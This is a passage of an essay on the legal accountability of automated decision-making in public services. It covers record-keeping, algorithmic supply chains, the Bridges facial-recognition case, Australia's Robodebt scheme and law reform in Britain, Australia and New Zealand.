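The log of the decision contains the claimant's details, her score and the officer's actions. The officer had the file open for forty seconds and typed "high risk". Another log from the same week shows that the same version of the model gave a score of 61 to a claim whose inputs differed from hers only in postcode, and the council paid that claim. The judge can see from the two logs that postcode made the difference, without needing an explanation of the model's internal weights.

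At the investigation stage, the council's audit had found that 95 of every 100 people flagged on the two estates were honest, compared with 85 elsewhere, but the council did nothing about it.

With these records, a court could find that the council relied on an irrelevant consideration, and perhaps that the officer never exercised judgment. The claimant could also argue indirect discrimination. The council could still reply that it is legitimate to consider whether an area has more proven fraud. The records establish the facts, but the judge has to decide whether a statistical link of this kind is relevant to one person's claim.

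The example is fairly easy because postcode has its own column. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) deals with a harder case. It calls for a new kind of administrative record because the reasons for a decision by one of the most advanced AI models exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people cannot currently interpret. Suppose the council had a language model read each claimant's letters and bank statements. The log would contain the file and the answer, but no list of factors. A foreign name might affect the answer even though nobody had chosen names as an input. A reviewer could still check by running the file again with a different name, if the council had kept that version of the model. Stewart proposes a right to test systems in roughly this way, without seeing their internals.

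### When the council does not control the system

Real councils have used something close to the invented system. In risk-based verification, software rates each benefit claim, and the rating determines how thoroughly the council checks it. The Department for Work and Pensions let all councils choose to use the scheme from April 2012, according to its *Local Authority Insight Survey*. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that a third of councils used it at one time. One supplier's model included age, gender, number of children and postcode profiles with names such as "Ethnicity Central". The supplier set the weights and kept them secret. Officers could sometimes raise a score but could not lower one that looked wrong.

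The department has since taken over the scoring of existing claims. Under the DWP's *A5/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, each council receives a monthly risk score for every housing benefit claim it is paying, and the department separately identifies the 400,000 riskiest. Big Brother Watch says councils have had to take part since 2022 and have very little say over whom they review. In the pilot, 68 per cent of high-risk claims involved an overpayment, but only 34 per cent of the later reviews changed what the person received. Some people lost their benefit because they did not send their documents in time. A claimant would need the records of such a decision from the council and the records of the model from the department.

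Commercial supply chains can be much longer. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, write that organisations increasingly rent AI as an online service and build it into their own products. One company sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. Typically no single organisation controls the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues now consider it too narrow to look at accountability from the perspective of a single organisation, as the 2021 framework and other work did.

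They call the limit of what each participant can see the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. This especially undermines the impact assessment, because the developer does not know all the ways customers will use the model, and customers do not know how the developer trained it. Even a careful assessment may be out of date after the next update. The relevance test is also harder to apply, because a firm near the start of the chain may not know to whom it will owe an account, and so cannot tell which records to keep.

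The 2021 framework partly anticipated this problem, as it included advice that organisations secure the power to audit suppliers. This is realistic when a council commissions its own software, but much less realistic when it rents a service from one of the largest cloud companies, which typically offer smaller customers standard terms and reserve the right to change the product. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it passes between firms and making AI providers learn about their customers, as banks do, but they offer no worked-out solution.

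*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that a risk may arise only when several firms' products interact, so that no firm could find it in its own records. It favours dividing responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew and could have prevented. That would require knowing which firms supply which others, but evidence on those relationships is still relatively limited, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

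### What happens to records inside organisations

Staff can change how they work, for better or worse, when they know that someone may read their records. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, an online research panel. Most respondents had five years' experience or less. The respondents worked in many sectors, including commerce and finance, so the results are not specific to government.

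Eighty-seven per cent said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. While 74 per cent said the records served to monitor or improve the system's performance, only 31 per cent mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Records that help an engineer find a bug may omit information that a court or other outside overseer needs.

Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one had seen people alter data in bulk to meet their targets before an audit and change it back afterwards. These are individuals' impressions of their workplaces, so they cannot show how often records are false.

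Forty-seven per cent said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. If managers at the invented council judged officers by the same log that a court would read, an officer who spent half an hour on a file would look slow beside the one who spent forty seconds. This might discourage the independent judgment that the log was supposed to prove.

Compulsory records can still lack the information a reviewer needs. Cobbe and colleagues left record formats to future guidance in 2021, and Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions that a reviewer should be able to answer from the record of a decision. He tried them on 25 statements that online platforms had filed in a public EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, the platform gave no written explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the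 form has a field for it. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with the French word for "empty". The sample is small, nearly all of it comes from a single day, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

Brandes also falsified one of his own sample records by changing a dissenting vote to agreement, and the altered record passed all four of his automatic checks. This kind of falsification could be exposed only by comparing the record with one that the decision-maker did not write. A council, for example, might compare an officer's statement that she read the file with the system's log of how long the file was open.

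### Evidence from public bodies

Other researchers soon built on the framework, for example in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). But no public body appears to have published a trial of it by late 2026, and *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on how to check AI in public services, still calls for studies inside public bodies.

The closest substitute is the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The auditors used their own criteria but looked at many of the same steps. In May 2024, the tax office was using 43 of its own AI models. Its internal rules required data ethics assessments, but three months later 74 per cent of the models had no completed assessment.

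The Australian National Audit Office also examined the 14 models that the tax office had put into use since July 2023. Staff had largely defined the problem each model was meant to solve and recorded who was responsible for what. Their record-keeping and their assessments of legal, privacy and ethical questions had gaps, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone was monitoring how the models performed in use. In the framework's terms, the tax office was fairly good at problem definition and weak on impact assessment and consequences. The auditors did not test whether a taxpayer or a court could have used the records to challenge a decision. The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations and already had a project under way to monitor its models across the organisation by December 2026.

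## Courts, failed systems and law reform, 2020 to 2026

Two months before Cobbe and colleagues' article appeared, South Wales Police lost in the Court of Appeal over its use of facial recognition. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) is one of the few cases in which an English court has examined in any detail whether an automated system complied with public law.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

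Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the force's cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software, AFR Locate, compared faces in a live video feed with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It deleted unmatched faces almost at once. When it found a match, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to approach the person. The force used the system about 50 times in two years and may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all of people it was not looking for.

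A lower court rejected Bridges's whole claim in 2019, but he won on three of his five grounds of appeal. The first concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A court had struck down SyRI under the same article because it was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal found AFR Locate proportionate but held that its use was not "in accordance with the law". Data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies still left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

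The judges left it to the police to write better policies. They hoped the policies would require the deletion of unmatched faces, rather than just describe it as something the software did. The difference matters because a later version of the software could change the setting.

The second failing was in the force's data protection impact assessment, which assumed that the force would comply with Article 8 and so did not deal with the risks created by officers' excessive discretion. The assessment did explain how the system worked and discuss Article 8, and the Court of Appeal dismissed some of the criticisms made of it. But an engineer who completes such an assessment carefully can still fail if nobody has first settled the project's legal basis.

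The third failing, a breach of the public sector equality duty, has the most direct consequences for anyone who buys software. The force had never tried to find out whether AFR Locate made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The force argued that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that checking matches did not provide the missing information about the software.

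A constable had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66 per cent were false, compared with 82 per cent of the 102 for women, though some of the women's false alerts involved the same two people. White people accounted for about 98 per cent of both the true and the false alerts. The court did not accept that the review settled the question of bias, because the figures covered only people who had set off an alert.

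Suppose 5,000 men and 500 women walk past a camera, which wrongly flags 50 of each. The false alerts are evenly split, but that is 1 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. South Wales Police could not calculate such rates because it had deleted the unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. It needed a separate test on faces whose sex and ethnicity the testers already knew.

The supplier would not release details of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. The Court of Appeal thought the refusal might be understandable but held that the force still had to discharge "its own, non-delegable, duty". The project's status as a trial did not help the force, since a trial is when a public body most needs to find such things out. Before signing a contract, a public body should therefore secure the right to test the product or have it independently tested.

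Police forces later commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 on a newer version of the software. It found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups at settings that required a closer match, but at looser settings false matches fell disproportionately on Black people.

Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. The equality duty is therefore useful to claimants who cannot inspect a system. But he won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, not a ban on the technology. On proportionality, the judges held that the effect on him was negligible, and that it did not count for more because the cameras had also scanned many other people. A system that does a little harm to many people may pass the proportionality test, at least when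 a claimant challenges particular uses of it and not the general policy.

### Robodebt

South Wales Police was still trying out its system when Bridges sued. In Australia, a much larger scheme ran for over four years before the government conceded in court that it was unlawful.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services used a scheme later known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

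Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job, claimed benefit and correctly reported that she was earning nothing. The software averaged her pay over the year's 26 fortnights, which came to A$1,000 each, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight for the six months she was on benefit. The department then asked her to explain the difference, perhaps years later. If she did not reply or could not find her old payslips, the department used the average to calculate a debt.

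Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its busiest, the scheme sent out roughly that many letters in a week. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Social security law made a debt depend on what someone had actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. The government accepted this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped using averages as the only basis for a debt. An English lawyer might call relying on averages a misreading of the statute or a failure to inquire into the facts. Existing law was enough to identify the fault, which supports Cobbe and colleagues' view that public law already contains much of the standard that these systems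 should meet.

Robodebt is much less encouraging about enforcement. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no precedent to rely on. In 2023, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

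It also shows a limit of reviewability, the 2021 record-keeping method. The government had a record of the most important fact, the legal advice, from the beginning, but such a record protects people only once an outsider with the power to act on it can read it.

### Why governments cancel systems

Litigation is only one way that bad systems end. In *Automating Public Services* (Carnegie UK, 2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues used public documents and news coverage to identify 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They examined some areas more closely, including fraud detection, child welfare and policing.

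Many of the cancellations had several causes. Legal action was one, but doubts about whether the system worked were more common, and campaigns and press investigations also played a large part. This complicates the idea that efficiency and legality conflict. A public body that adopted a system to save money may have abandoned it because it didn't save any, without ever asking whether it was lawful.

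The sample includes only publicized cancellations and has no comparison group of systems that survived. It cannot show how many unlawful systems are still running, or whether lawsuits work better than protests. But it suggests that judges see only a small part of what goes wrong.

### Whether judicial review is enough

The legal rules in Bridges and Robodebt fitted the facts quite well. Anna Huggins, an Australian legal scholar, argues in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021) that other rules do not fit government algorithms, and that both legal doctrine and regulation will have to change.

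Many legal rules are too complex to turn easily into code, but Robodebt is not a good example of this. A programmer could easily have coded a rule about fortnightly earnings. The department lacked the data to apply that rule and applied a different one.

Huggins also notes that Australian courts have required a human mental process for a valid decision, as in *Pintarich*. If a fully automated output is not a "decision", it may also be hard to challenge. Parliament can solve part of this problem by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as Australian social security law does. Such a clause settles who made the decision, but the decision still involves no human mental process.

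The last mismatch Huggins identifies is that the rule against bias does not readily cover a skewed model. Her objection is weaker in Britain, at least for race, sex and the other protected characteristics. Bridges won under the equality duty without showing that anyone was prejudiced or that the software was skewed, and Australian federal law has no equally broad duty. The objection still holds where a model is unfair to a group that the Equality Act does not protect, such as people with irregular incomes.

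Even where the rules fit, courts can apply them only if somebody brings a case. Tomlinson and McGurk write in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* that very few disputes about government AI in Britain have reached a full judgment. They also describe a rare judicial review of a simpler, rule-based system, in which the department warned that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operations and cost a great deal. Such a warning becomes stronger the longer a public body relies on a system before anyone challenges it. Sales has been saying for several years that a rethink is needed.

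Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, also writing in 2025, proposes two ways to make judicial review more effective. Public bodies would have to assess a system before deploying it, and their duty of candour would extend to an algorithmic audit. That duty requires a public body defending a judicial review to give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts. At present, a council might satisfy it by handing over its policy and the claimant's file. An audit would also show the court how the system treats people in general.

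An audit would help a claimant who has already reached court, but the duty of candour does not help someone who never learns that software was involved. Assessment before deployment could protect that person too, if public bodies took it seriously. South Wales Police wrote an assessment that got the law wrong, and the Australian Taxation Office had not completed the assessments its own rules required for most of its models. Someone outside the public body would probably have to check these assessments.

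Judges might also be able to do more with existing rules. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, starts from the *Tameside* case. The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could make the selection without those teachers. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should likewise have to inquire into the system, including whether it is reliable and suited to the task.

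But courts apply this duty lightly. A public body decides for itself how far to inquire, and a judge intervenes only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts this is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the less rational it is to know nothing about it. That is plausible for a council that has never asked its supplier for an error rate, but less so for one that asked, received a reassuring brochure and looked no further. The equality duty requires more, since the judges in Bridges expected the police to take reasonable steps to find out.

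"Centering the Law in the Digital State" survives these objections as an account of what officials and engineers should aim for. Bridges and Robodebt were both about ordinary legal duties that the project teams could have built in from the start. But events since 2020 don't support the hope that courts will reliably enforce those duties by themselves. Claims come late and depend on information that claimants often lack, and the technology can stay in use even after a court declares that its use was unlawful.

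### Where law reform stands

Britain has since loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22, which Cobbe relied on in 2019. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. As a safeguard, people affected have had the right since 5 February 2026 to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A public body still needs a power under administrative law to make decisions this way.

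These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. The invented council's officer had the file open for forty seconds. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the claimant loses the new rights and has to rely on the common law. Huq hopes the duty of inquiry can fill that gap.

It is still difficult to find out which systems exist. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register, which listed 55 tools used in administrative decisions as of 2025. The government's register has more than a hundred entries, according to Tomlinson and McGurk, but it covers a wider range of uses, including chatbots that direct telephone calls and tools that look for unusual VAT returns or assess the fraud risk of advance benefit payments. Neither register lists all the systems in use.

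In September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee called for an AI Bill covering the whole supply chain and for a single regulator with the power to enforce it.

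The main reform project on public decisions belongs to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) calls a coherent legal framework for automated decision-making arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It says that judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions and that basic questions remain unanswered, such as whether a public body may lawfully use a system to carry out a particular statutory function.

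The Law Commission had suggested the topic in 2021, but paused work on the programme in 2023 and resumed it only after the 2024 election. The project will begin by identifying important government systems and the legal barriers they face, then look for general solutions and work with particular departments. It could produce an overarching legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or merely a guide to best practice, which would leave Britain relying on soft law. The Commission does not appear to have published anything further from the project by early December 2026.

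Australia has had a firm recommendation for longer, from the Robodebt Royal Commission, which called for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations at least in principle (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). A public consultation followed and drew over 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In April 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney still complained that "nothing has changed" (*Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*). In July, the government made a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making one of its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

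Chaney introduced her own bill in September. According to the summary on a parliamentary tracking site, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require risk assessments and meaningful explanations, set up a public register and generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments. It would not itself authorise any automation. Australian legislative drafters already tell departments, in OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), that a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision itself.

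New Zealand is considering whether to adopt such a requirement. The justice minister requested a review in April 2026. According to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), agencies without a clear framework risk acting unlawfully, but may also avoid useful technology out of unnecessary caution. The review will consider whether any new rules should cover software that only scores, sorts or recommends, as well as software that makes the final decision. The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028.
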